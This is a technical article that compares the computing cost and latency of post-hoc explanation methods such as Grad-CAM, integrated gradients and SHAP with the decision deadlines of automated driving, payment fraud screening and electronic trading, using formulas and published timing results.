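# Post-hoc explanations under real-time deadlines in driving and trading

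## Post-hoc explanations and the deadlines of real-time systems

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure computes afterwards. A common form is a heatmap laid over a photograph, with the strongest colours on the pixels that most influenced the output. Doctors, bank staff and engineers use post-hoc methods for models too complex to interpret directly, and they can usually wait for the explanations. Automated cars and electronic trading systems leave much less time, because their models have to make a new decision many times a second, whether or not anyone has explained the last one.

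When a camera frame in a car shows a cyclist near the kerb, the planning software has about a tenth of a second to produce a path before the next frame arrives. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 metres in that time. When the best price of a share changes, a trading firm's model may have only a few microseconds (millionths of a second) to turn that update into a forecast if the firm's order is to arrive ahead of its rivals'.

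An explanation of a driving or trading decision could arrive before the system acts, when someone or something can still stop the action, shortly afterwards, while a person is still watching, or months later, from a record. The method's computing time limits when the explanation can arrive, and the timing that matters depends on the person or program that wants it. Correctness is a separate question from timing, because even a quick explanation can be wrong, and a correct one may take so long that nobody can change the decision.

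### Attribution and faithfulness

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts post-hoc explanation with ante-hoc explanation, which means building a model, such as a decision tree, that people can follow without extra tools. Most post-hoc methods in driving and finance produce an attribution, which scores each input feature or image region by its influence on the output. The program that computes the scores is called the explainer. A common alternative is the counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have altered the output.

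An attribution method must assign a score to each of an input's $d$ features, but it has only one prediction to fit them to. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method therefore adds its own requirements, for example that the scores sum to the output. Two methods with different requirements can explain the same decision differently without either containing a mistake.

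Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper's example is a second model that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones for the first model's decisions. People may well accept these explanations, but nothing guarantees that they reflect the first model's computation. In a car, a heatmap centred on a pedestrian looks right even if the network braked because of a shadow on the road. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

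### How the main attribution methods work

Every method here works by running the model again, in whole or in part. A forward pass runs a network from input to output. A backward pass goes from the output back towards the input and computes gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if a value in the input or inside the network changed slightly.

#### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, a common kind of network for camera images. Such a network passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid whose values are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps of the last convolutional layer and first works out how much each map matters to a class, say "pedestrian":

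$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $c$ is the class and $y^c$ is the network's score for it, before the conversion into a probability. $A_{ij}^k$ is the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. The formula averages the gradients over the whole map, and the average $\alpha_k^c$ becomes the map's weight. The second step multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together:

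$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only regions with a positive influence on the class remain. The result, $L^c$, is a heatmap no finer than the feature maps. In the image network VGG, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. $y^c$ can be any output with a gradient, so an engineer could use a steering angle instead of a class score.

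#### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes how the output changes close to the input, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

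Their remedy begins with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. Integrated gradients then accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

$F$ is the network, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The subscript $i$ picks out one feature, such as one pixel, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

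$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{s}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each of the $m$ steps needs its own forward and backward pass to compute a gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

The exact scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so users can check an approximation by comparing its total with this difference. In the one-variable example, the full integral correctly assigns $x$ a score of 1, while twenty steps give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.98. A shortfall means that users need to take more steps. The original paper also presented the method as unique in certain respects. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the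 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those claims, and offers four new sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models, with the features as players and the output as the payoff. The score of feature $i$ is

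$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

In this formula, $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $|F|$ and $|S|$ are their sizes. The input values of the features in $S$ are $x_S$, and $f_S(x_S)$ is the model's output given only those values. The difference in square brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction weights the subsets so that every order in which the features could be added counts equally.

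The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. A payment model with 29 features has about 537 million of them, which is why almost everyone works with samples. KernelSHAP, the sampled version that Lundberg and Lee introduced, draws a number of masks, each a list of which features are present and which are absent. Since most models cannot run with a feature missing, the explainer has to fill the gaps, and *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) describes the usual way: present features keep the values of the case in hand, and absent ones take theirs from a random data instance. (This treats the features as independent of one another, which payment amounts and account histories, for instance, are not.) The explainer runs the model on every filled-in mask and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, whose coefficients are the estimated Shapley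 values. The weight of a mask is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ the number present in mask $z'$. With four features, a mask that has one or three of them present gets a weight of 0.25, and a mask with two gets 0.125. Masks that isolate a feature, or remove only that feature, therefore count for most.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a very small problem. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both. For an input of 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to the first number, because that number is always the smaller on the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley values attribute half to each number, because the output stays at zero unless both change from the baseline. They call a preference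 for either answer "somewhat subjective".

#### LIME and occlusion

LIME, from Ribeiro and Singh's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a prediction by fitting a simple, readable model to the original model's behaviour near that input. Occlusion, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers each part of an image in turn with a grey square and records how the output changes.

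### Latency, throughput and deadlines

Latency is the time from the arrival of an input to the delivery of a result, and throughput is the number of results per second. Engineers can raise throughput without reducing latency. *GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner built around a language model. The planner ran on a research vehicle in city traffic but did not steer it. One graphics processor (GPU) starts to process the camera images of the next frame while a second GPU is still computing the plan for the current one. This overlap produces more plans per second, but each plan takes as long as it would without the overlap.

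Engineers of real-time systems look at tail latency because slow cases are hard to see in an average. They usually measure the 99th percentile, or p99, which is the latency that 99% of runs stay within. The p99 does not limit how late the other 1% may be. In a system that handles ten frames a second, that 1% averages one frame every ten seconds.

*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a study of a money-laundering detector for instant payments, shows two further problems with measuring latency. First, many tools compute percentiles by interpolating between measured values. For 99 fast requests and one of 900 milliseconds (ms), this can produce a p99 of 14 ms, a latency that no request had. Second, adding the p99 figures for each stage can give the wrong p99 for the whole decision. In Abolfadl's system, the stage figures add up to about 12.4 ms, but the p99 for the whole decision was 8.0 ms, because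 the slowest database lookup and the slowest search happened in different requests. To find out how an explainer would affect tail latency, a team therefore has to measure the complete chain with the explainer in it.

A result that misses a hard deadline is worthless or counts as a failure, while one that misses a preferred deadline only loses some of its value. Winter and colleagues' planner treats fresh input as a hard requirement and drops stale frames. Repeated misses could be dangerous, but missing one frame is not necessarily so, because each plan covers the next three seconds and the vehicle can keep following the previous one.

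### Time budgets in driving, payments and trading

In driving, the sensor rate sets the deadline. The planner in *GridDriver* receives sensor input 10 times a second, which leaves 100 ms per frame. The planning pass, including image processing, takes 32.7 ms, about a third of that time. On the vehicle, however, the complete system produced 9.4 plans a second, slightly below the sensor rate, because moving, synchronising and preparing the sensor data took up the rest of the time.

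Payment screening has latency budgets of a similar size, but they are set by law and customer patience. Regulation (EU) 2024/886 requires payment providers in the euro area to complete instant transfers within ten seconds at any hour. Within that hard limit, Abolfadl chose a p99 budget of 200 ms for detection, explanation and decision together. The system met this budget easily on simulated payments and an ordinary laptop processor. In *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems*, Ismail and Karaarslan (2026) work to a tighter limit of under 50 ms per decision for card and account fraud.

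The fastest trading systems work on a much shorter timescale. STAC, a company that audits computer systems for the finance industry, runs a benchmark called STAC-ML for models that process live market data. It uses three sizes of LSTM (long short-term memory network), a model that reads a sequence of values step by step. *Myrtle.ai Halves Latency in Financial Machine Learning Inference Benchmark Record with VOLLO* (2026), the vendor's announcement of audit results released on 29 April 2026, reports record p99 latencies of under 2 microseconds for the smallest model, LSTM_A, under 3 for LSTM_B and under 8 for LSTM_C. The system ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure for a particular task. The vendor has since announced records for gradient-boosted trees in *myrtle.ai's VOLLO sets new STAC-ML records for gradient-boosted tree inference* (2026).

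NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* reports latencies of 4.70, 7.10 and 15.80 microseconds for the same benchmark on a GPU. It puts LSTM_B at about six times the size of LSTM_A, and LSTM_C at about 200 times the size of LSTM_A. Timing starts when a new value arrives and stops when the model's output appears. It excludes preparatory calculations on earlier values in the sequence and the sending of the order to the exchange. The figures therefore show how quickly the fastest equipment can complete one step of the work, while a trading firm's real deadline depends on how quickly its competitors react.

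NVIDIA notes that microseconds can decide who wins an order among firms with servers next to the exchange's own. Much trading is slower. In a 2026 sales document, the server maker Supermicro recommends FPGAs for high-frequency trading and order execution, and GPUs with larger models for mid-frequency trading, market sentiment analysis and risk calculations, where throughput and versatility matter more. A strategy that holds a position for hours leaves time for an explanation that would come far too late for a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices to buy and sell.

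| Setting | Decision | Time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving planner (Winter and colleagues) | New path for each frame | 100 ms per frame, of which 32.7 ms for planning | Sensor rate of 10 Hz |
| Fraud screening (Ismail and Karaarslan) | Approve or flag a payment | Under 50 ms | Design target |
| Instant euro payments (Abolfadl) | Approve or flag a transfer | 200 ms at p99, within a 10-second limit | Design target within EU law |
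| Fastest trading, FPGA (STAC) | Forecast from a market update | p99 under 2, 3 and 8 microseconds for three model sizes | Competition |
| Fastest trading, GPU (NVIDIA) | Forecast from a market update | p99 of 4.70, 7.10 and 15.80 microseconds for the same models | Competition |
| Mid-frequency trading and risk (Supermicro) | Trading signal or risk figure | Slower, with no common figure | Strategy |

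### Who uses an explanation, and by when

The deadline is strictest when a program uses explanations to monitor the model. Such a program might reject a braking command if the attribution lay entirely on the sky, or hold back an order if one corrupted price accounted for the whole forecast. It needs the explanation early enough to intervene before the action takes effect. That allows part of the 100 ms frame in driving and only microseconds in the fastest trading, where even exchanging signals between a processor and a GPU takes microseconds. On a GPU suited to trading sites, NVIDIA measured 2.5 microseconds at p99 for such an exchange with no model calculation, which is longer than the audited FPGA system needed for a complete run of LSTM_A.

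A driver or passenger needs the explanation soon enough after the event to connect the two. Winter and colleagues' model writes a short sentence about each plan, which takes 153 ms on average, and keeps it on the screen for at least two seconds. But frequent text and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger, and while people expect to hear at once that a light has turned green, they do not want the same long manoeuvre explained repeatedly. Winter and colleagues warn that late or excessive explanations may be less useful, and that free-form sentences may not faithfully represent the driving decision. In trading, nobody can review individual orders at microsecond speed, but a trader can change or stop the strategy, so an explanation that arrives within seconds or minutes may still be in time.

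For a compliance officer, the number of cases can matter more than the delay in any one of them. Abolfadl assumes a team that can investigate 200 alerts a day, so explanations must be produced at that rate. If the team suspects a crime, its report to the authorities must state grounds that a human investigator can verify. Time pressure is greater when the payment is on hold during the review, as in Ismail and Karaarslan's design, where a human expert receives the flagged payment with its attribution and decides whether to block it. Regulators generally become involved later still, on timetables set by law.

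An investigator reconstructing a crash or a market disruption may start days or months after the event, and can let an explainer run for hours. The investigator's real deadline is the moment of the decision, because anything the system doesn't record then may be impossible to recover. Winter and colleagues log sensor timestamps, the vehicle's state and its navigation inputs. Abolfadl's system logs the model version, the code revision and the explanation with every decision. Each log entry is linked to the previous one so that later tampering can be detected.

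## Why an explanation can take longer than the decision

A model makes its decision in one forward pass. Depending on the method, an explainer may need a tiny fraction of another pass or several thousand more, and the number of extra passes largely determines which deadlines it can meet. The driving planner in *GridDriver* spends 32.7 ms of each 100 ms frame on its planning pass. Even if the vehicle's computer had nothing else to do, it would have time for only two more passes of that length before the frame ended.

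### Counting passes

Gradient methods add backward passes. A backward pass multiplies by the same weights as the forward pass, but in the opposite direction, so computing how the output depends on the input takes about as much arithmetic as the decision did. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as much because it also computes a gradient for every weight. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step. Grad-CAM needs one backward pass, which can stop at the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. *FAME* (2026), a study of heatmaps for image classification and face recognition, attributes the speed of the two fastest methods in its comparison, both Grad-CAM variants, to this short backward pass.

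Sampling methods alter the input, rerun the model and record how the output changes, so they don't need gradients. Occlusion needs one forward pass per patch, and KernelSHAP and LIME need one per mask. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting class score, which takes one forward pass per map.

D-RISE explains the output of object detectors, the networks that find cars and pedestrians in a camera image and draw a box around each. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues introduced it in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). The method covers the image with random masks and weights each mask by how closely a detection on the masked image matches the original detection. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so engineers can use it without access to the network's internals.

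Users choose the number of steps or masks. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) compared explanation methods on medical data in *Don't be fooled*. They tried 64 to 1,024 steps for integrated gradients and 512 to 8,192 masks for LIME and SHAP, and kept the settings that gave the best explanations on validation data. The table below shows how much computation typical settings would need on ResNet-18, a common image classifier. One forward pass on a 224 by 224 pixel image takes about 1.8 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). In practice, D-RISE would run on a detector, which usually needs more arithmetic per pass.

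| Method | Passes through the model | Example setting | Multiply-adds on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision itself | 1 forward | | 1.8 billion |
| Grad-CAM, after the decision | Part of 1 backward | Last convolutional layer | About 25,000 |
| Occlusion | 1 forward per patch | 49 patches | 88 billion |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | 100 steps | 360 billion |
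| KernelSHAP or LIME | 1 forward per mask | 512 masks | 920 billion |
| Score-CAM | 1 forward per feature map | 512 maps | 920 billion |
| D-RISE | 1 forward per mask | 2,000 masks | 3.6 trillion |

The counts are for explaining a single output. Jethani and colleagues show that an explanation of one class can make that class look more likely than it is, because it understates the evidence for the others. They therefore want users to consider the explanations for all the other classes too, though they suspect that this demands unrealistic mental effort. With ten classes, a gradient method would need ten backward passes to produce all the explanations, while a sampling method needs no extra passes because every forward pass returns the scores of all classes.

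### Grad-CAM on ResNet-18

The figure of 25,000 for Grad-CAM follows from the simple way in which ResNet-18 ends. The last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. The network averages each map over its 49 cells, and one linear layer turns the 512 averages into class scores:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Here $w_k^c$ is the linear layer's weight for map $k$ and class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant. Each cell of map $k$ enters the score with the same factor, so its gradient is simply that factor:

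$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{49}$$

Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the map. Since all 49 are equal, the average is again $w_k^c/49$, and the heatmap becomes

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k^c A^k\right)$$

The weights are known before the image arrives, and the decision has already produced the feature maps, so a backward pass has nothing left to compute. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this for all networks of this type. They show that Grad-CAM's weights are the same, up to a constant, as those of an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which takes them directly from the linear layer.

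Multiplying 512 maps of 49 cells by their weights takes 25,088 multiply-adds, or 0.0014% of the computation used to make the decision. The linear layer takes twenty times as many to score 1,000 classes. Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the photograph takes more, about 200,000 multiply-adds with the usual interpolation, which blends four cells for each pixel. This is still only about 0.01% of the decision's computation.

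For this kind of network, the heatmap's 49 cells before the ReLU add up to the class score minus the constant $b^c$, so each cell's value is its exact contribution to the score. The heatmap is less exact about where in the photograph each contribution comes from, because each cell's value depends on a much larger area than the 32 by 32 pixels the cell covers.

Many networks have more complicated final layers and need a real backward pass, but that pass often takes little computation. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its feature maps, with about 124 million weights in total. Going back through those layers takes about 0.8% as many multiply-adds as the full forward pass, which takes 15.5 billion.

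### Why Grad-CAM is slow in practice

Measured times are far longer than this arithmetic suggests. *F-CAM* (2021) reports that, with a ResNet-50 classifier on a Tesla P100 GPU, CAM took 0.3 ms and Grad-CAM took 27.8 ms, although the two methods use the same weights on a network with this ending. A forward pass may account for part of the gap. CAM's 0.3 ms cannot include one, because the paper's own method, a single forward pass through the same classifier and a small extra network, took 18.5 ms. But even if a forward pass took up 18.5 ms of Grad-CAM's time, the remaining 9.3 ms would be about 30 times what CAM needed.

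The usual cause is automatic differentiation, which frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use to compute gradients for training. While the network runs, the framework records each operation and stores the intermediate results, called activations, that it will need to calculate the gradients. It then works through this record in reverse, in what is called the backward pass. Recording takes time and memory, so systems in operation switch it off and discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. An explainer that starts after the decision therefore has no record and must run the network again with recording on. Unless the programmer limits the backward pass, the framework may also continue past the feature maps to the first layer and compute weight gradients that only training needs.

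Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) measured how much time Grad-CAM adds to a ResNet-18's decision, as part of work on TinyML (machine learning on very small devices). With standard software on CPUs and GPUs, the explanation added more than twice the time of the decision. They attribute this to automatic differentiation at run time. They instead derived the gradients analytically when compiling the model and fixed the order of all calculations in advance. On an FPGA, this reduced the added time to less than 1% of the decision time.

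That result fits the algebra for ResNet-18, but the experiment changed the chip as well as the software, and it measured each overhead relative to the decision time on the same device. It therefore doesn't show how much faster explanations would be on an ordinary GPU if the gradients were prepared in advance. The speedup should be large because so little arithmetic remains, but starting even a tiny calculation on a GPU takes some microseconds. That delay is short enough for a car, but in the fastest trading it would be as long as the decision.

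Many deployed models cannot run a backward pass because engineers often convert a trained network for an inference engine, a program that contains only the forward operations and runs them faster. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes the same obstacle for language models. Gradient methods need the model's weights and gradients, which hosted services do not provide, and they are impractical with the compressed GGUF files that many people use to run language models on their own computers. A team can keep a second copy of the network in the training framework, but then it explains the copy, which may differ slightly from the deployed version. With a network like ResNet-18, it is simpler to have the engine output the last feature maps together with the class scores, then compute the explanation in a few lines of ordinary code.

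### Detectors and transformers

Cars need a detector, which scores individual boxes, rather than just a classifier that gives one label to the whole picture. Several further layers usually lie between a detector's feature maps and the score of a particular box, so the factor $w_k^c/49$ no longer applies. *ODAM* (2023), a gradient method for detectors, shows that ordinary Grad-CAM highlights every object of the same class. If a car brakes for one pedestrian out of five, a heatmap of all five is of little help. ODAM produces a separate heatmap for each object and each predicted property, such as the class probability or a box coordinate.

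With automatic differentiation, each output being explained normally needs its own backward pass. For a street scene with 11 objects, explaining the class and four box coordinates of each object would take 55 backward passes.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) shows how latency grows with the number of detected regions, even in a system that produces no explanations. Its traffic-sign recogniser runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and vehicles, and classifies detected regions one after another. A frame without detections took about 31 ms. Each region added about 20 ms, and a frame with 11 regions, the most in the video, took about 259 ms. An explainer that makes one heatmap per object would also slow down in crowded frames, so its average latency over a quiet drive would give little idea of its tail latency.

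Vision transformers divide an image into patches and pass information between them through attention layers. Many predict the class from an additional element, the class token, instead of averaging over the patches. The patches' final values then have no influence on the class score, so their gradients are zero, and Grad-CAM has to go back through at least one attention layer to get a heatmap. In a network with twelve such layers, going back through one is a small part of a full backward pass, but the weights of the last layer cannot replace this step.

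### Measured times for sampling methods

Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, compared three explainers for object detectors on a Tesla T4 GPU. D-RISE and D-CLOSE, which places its masks over image segments of several sizes, each used 2,000 masks. G-CAME is a variant of Grad-CAM that concentrates the heatmap around the detected object. These are the results for a detector called Faster R-CNN on the MS-COCO collection of photographs:

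| Method | Time per explanation | Faithfulness score | Strongest point inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CAME | 0.54 s | 0.549 | 96.1% |
| D-CLOSE | 71.42 s | 0.863 | 88.5% |
| D-RISE | 99.11 s | 0.715 | 84.1% |

D-RISE took about 50 ms per mask, including any time spent preparing masked images and comparing detections. To finish 2,000 masks one by one within a 100 ms frame, it would need to process each in 50 microseconds. G-CAME is far quicker, but it would still miss that deadline by 440 ms, or more than four frames.

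The faithfulness score uses two tests to measure how closely a heatmap follows the detector. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks how quickly the detector's confidence falls. The insertion test adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order and tracks how quickly confidence rises. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. D-CLOSE scored highest and G-CAME lowest with both detectors and on both sets of photographs. G-CAME's heatmaps nevertheless looked the most convincing, because G-CAME was always best at placing its strongest point on the object.

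A longer calculation does not necessarily produce a more faithful explanation. The insertion and deletion tests may favour D-RISE and D-CLOSE because they alter the image in much the same way as those methods' masks. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) used the same kind of score for image classifiers and found less consistent differences. On ImageNet photographs, Score-CAM took 4.04 seconds and scored 43.8 out of 100, while Grad-CAM took 0.028 seconds and scored 43.0. XGrad-CAM, which like Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, scored higher than both, at 46.2. On photographs of diseased plants, however, Score-CAM scored 47.3 and Grad-CAM 30.8.

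*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) tests Eigen-CAM, a method that is both slow and insensitive to the classifier. The paper compares heatmaps from before and after the weights of the network's final classification layer were replaced with random numbers, which left the network unable to classify anything. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed a great deal, with a correlation of 0.33 between the two versions. Eigen-CAM's heatmaps took more than four times as long to compute and did not change at all. Eigen-CAM finds the dominant pattern in the feature maps and does not use the class score, so more computing time would not make it explain the classification.

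Sampling also makes explanations slow for language models that make other kinds of decisions. Delaunay tested typed decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in one forward pass instead of writing text. Software uses such models to route requests or screen them for attacks. On a Radeon RX 9070 XT, a consumer graphics card, the five fastest models answered in 23 to 127 ms on a benchmark of attacks against chatbots. A SHAP explanation with 512 masks, each of which deletes some of the words, took 13 to 54 seconds on the same models. For Nimble-9B, an answer took about a third of a second and the explanation took 290 seconds.

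The number of passes accounts for these times. For each of two questions, Delaunay evaluates 512 masks, the full text and the empty text, which makes 1,028 evaluations per text. Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model that Delaunay included for comparison, handled 14.2 short requests a second when it processed four at once. At that rate, 1,028 evaluations would take 72 seconds, and the measured time was 71. Only very short texts can avoid sampling, because nine words have 512 subsets and the masks can cover them all.

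Delaunay considers it feasible to produce an explanation in under a minute on local hardware, and this is feasible for an audit. But hundreds of passes through the model may still yield a poor summary of it. On yes/no questions about pairs of sentences, the additive formula that KernelSHAP fits to the masked outputs explained only about 3% of the variation in those outputs in the median case. The resulting scores can still divide credit fairly between the words, but they would not predict how the model reacts when several words change together.

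### What timing tables measure

Published explanation times depend on the software as well as the method. Jethani and colleagues ran their comparison on one processor core and an AMD MI50 GPU. For 2,163 heart recordings, Grad-CAM took 56.39 minutes and integrated gradients took 15.82 minutes. For 2,500 photographs of the retina, Grad-CAM took 31.11 minutes and integrated gradients took 3,902.53 minutes, or nearly three days.

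Integrated gradients used at least 64 steps in both cases, so the number of passes cannot explain why it was faster than Grad-CAM on the heart recordings. Network size cannot explain it either, because Grad-CAM took 1.56 seconds for a short heart signal but only 0.75 seconds for a retina image of 544 by 544 pixels, which went through a 121-layer network. The most likely explanation is fixed overhead, for example if the software prepared a new gradient calculation for every recording. Integrated gradients can spread that overhead over many steps by sending them to the GPU together. The paper correctly says that Grad-CAM needs only one gradient, but its description of the method as especially efficient does not match the times for the heart recordings.

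In other studies, Grad-CAM's reported speed varies by a factor of about 65. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) took 10 seconds to process 210 images with Grad-CAM and over 46 minutes with RISE, the random-mask method for classifiers that D-RISE is based on. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports 3.10 seconds for a single Grad-CAM explanation, despite using a faster GPU.

| Study | Network and GPU | Grad-CAM, per explanation | Another method in the same study |
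|---|---|---|---|
| *F-CAM* | ResNet-50, P100 | 0.028 s | Score-CAM, 9.3 s |
| *Fusion-CAM* | ResNet-50 | 0.028 s | Score-CAM, 4.04 s |
| *What You See is What You Classify* | ResNet-50, P100 | 0.05 s | RISE, 13 s |
| Jethani and colleagues, retina images | DenseNet-121, MI50 | 0.75 s | Integrated gradients, 94 s |
| *SVD-Fusion CAM* | EfficientNet-B1, T4 | 0.92 s | Score-CAM, 7.5 s |
| Jethani and colleagues, heart recordings | 34-layer ResNet, MI50 | 1.56 s | Integrated gradients, 0.44 s |
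| *One Explanation is Not Enough* | ImageNet classifier, V100 | 3.10 s | I-GOS, 4.96 s |

*SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that Score-CAM took 7,496 ms. Score-CAM runs one forward pass per channel, and the last convolutional layer of EfficientNet-B1 has 1,280 channels, so each pass took less than 6 ms if the software ran all of them. Batching reduces the time per pass, but not by enough to explain why Grad-CAM took 916 ms for one forward and one backward pass. Most of that time must have been overhead rather than the network's arithmetic.

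A single time from such a table is therefore weak evidence of how long a method would take in a car. The tables also give averages or totals, but a system with a deadline needs a p99. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, the standard deviation between images was 140 to 190 ms, longer than a whole frame of the driving planner. Methods that search for an explanation can be much less predictable. *One Explanation is Not Enough* looks for small sets of image regions that are enough for the classifier to recognise the object. Its widest search took 28 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 25 seconds, because some images need far more searching than others. Engineers can at least plan for the time a method takes when it uses a fixed number of passes.

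### Which delays engineers can remove

Grad-CAM takes longer than the decision in common software, but the method itself does not require this. If a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the heatmap takes almost no arithmetic, and engineers can obtain it by exporting the feature maps and the layer's weights. Other convolutional networks need a short backward pass, which engineers can derive in advance. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects and outputs to explain, and a detector in a busy street may have dozens. Grad-CAM could still be fast enough for a program that checks a driving decision before the car acts on it. However, the low scores of G-CAME in *ODExAI* are a reason to doubt that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are faithful enough for such a check.

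This low-compute method requires a network with convolutional feature maps. The LSTMs and gradient-boosted trees in the trading benchmarks have none, so trading firms need other methods.

Integrated gradients requires repeated passes through the model because its definition uses gradients along a whole path. Users can take fewer steps, but the scores become less exact.

Sampling methods are slow because they rely only on the model's outputs, so they must run it on many altered inputs. The masks do not depend on one another, so engineers can process many in parallel, on one or several chips. This shortens the wait without reducing the computation, and how much it helps depends on the model. In Delaunay's tests, sending four requests at once raised Tev1-4B's output from about 8 answers a second to 22, but d1-3B's only from about 43 to 51. Using fewer masks, or training a second network to predict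 the scores, reduces the computation but makes the explanation less exact.

In the fastest trading, even very quick passes add up to more time than an order can be delayed. The smallest model in the STAC benchmark produces a result in under 2 microseconds. At that speed, running 512 masks in a row would take about a millisecond, which is too short for a trader watching a screen to notice but some 500 times as long as the decision. The real figure would probably be higher, because changing an earlier value in the sequence means repeating preparatory calculations that the benchmark leaves out.

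## Running the explanation before, beside or after the decision

A slow explainer delays the decision only if the system waits for it. In an in-line arrangement, the car brakes or the order goes to the exchange only after the explainer has explained the model's output. In a parallel arrangement, the system acts on the output immediately and sends a copy of the input to an explainer, which works while the model makes its next decisions. In a deferred arrangement, the system saves the input and computes an explanation only when somebody asks for one.

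Only an in-line explainer allows a program to stop the action itself, though a parallel one can still warn about the decisions that follow.

### In line: the action waits

The latency of an in-line system is a sum:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{inf}} + T_{\text{xai}} + T_{\text{comm}}$$

$T_{\text{inf}}$ is the time the model needs for its output, $T_{\text{xai}}$ the time for the explanation, and $T_{\text{comm}}$ the time to move data between the programs. Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, measured these terms in the controller of a mobile phone network. Such controllers typically repeat their work every 10 to 100 ms. Their LSTM model predicts the download speed of a phone mounted on a moving robot. The explainer shared one GPU with the model and the radio signal processing.

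| Explainer | Prediction | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 ms | | 5.3 ms |
| Attention weights | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Attention weights and integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP, 16 samples | 5.2 ms | About 15 ms | About 20.4 ms |

The model already computes attention weights to set how much it draws on each earlier moment. They fit even the fastest loop, which is 10 ms, whether used alone or with integrated gradients. SHAP fits only loops longer than about 20 ms, and Basaran and Dressler timed it offline. Communication took only 0.2 ms because all the programs ran in one place.

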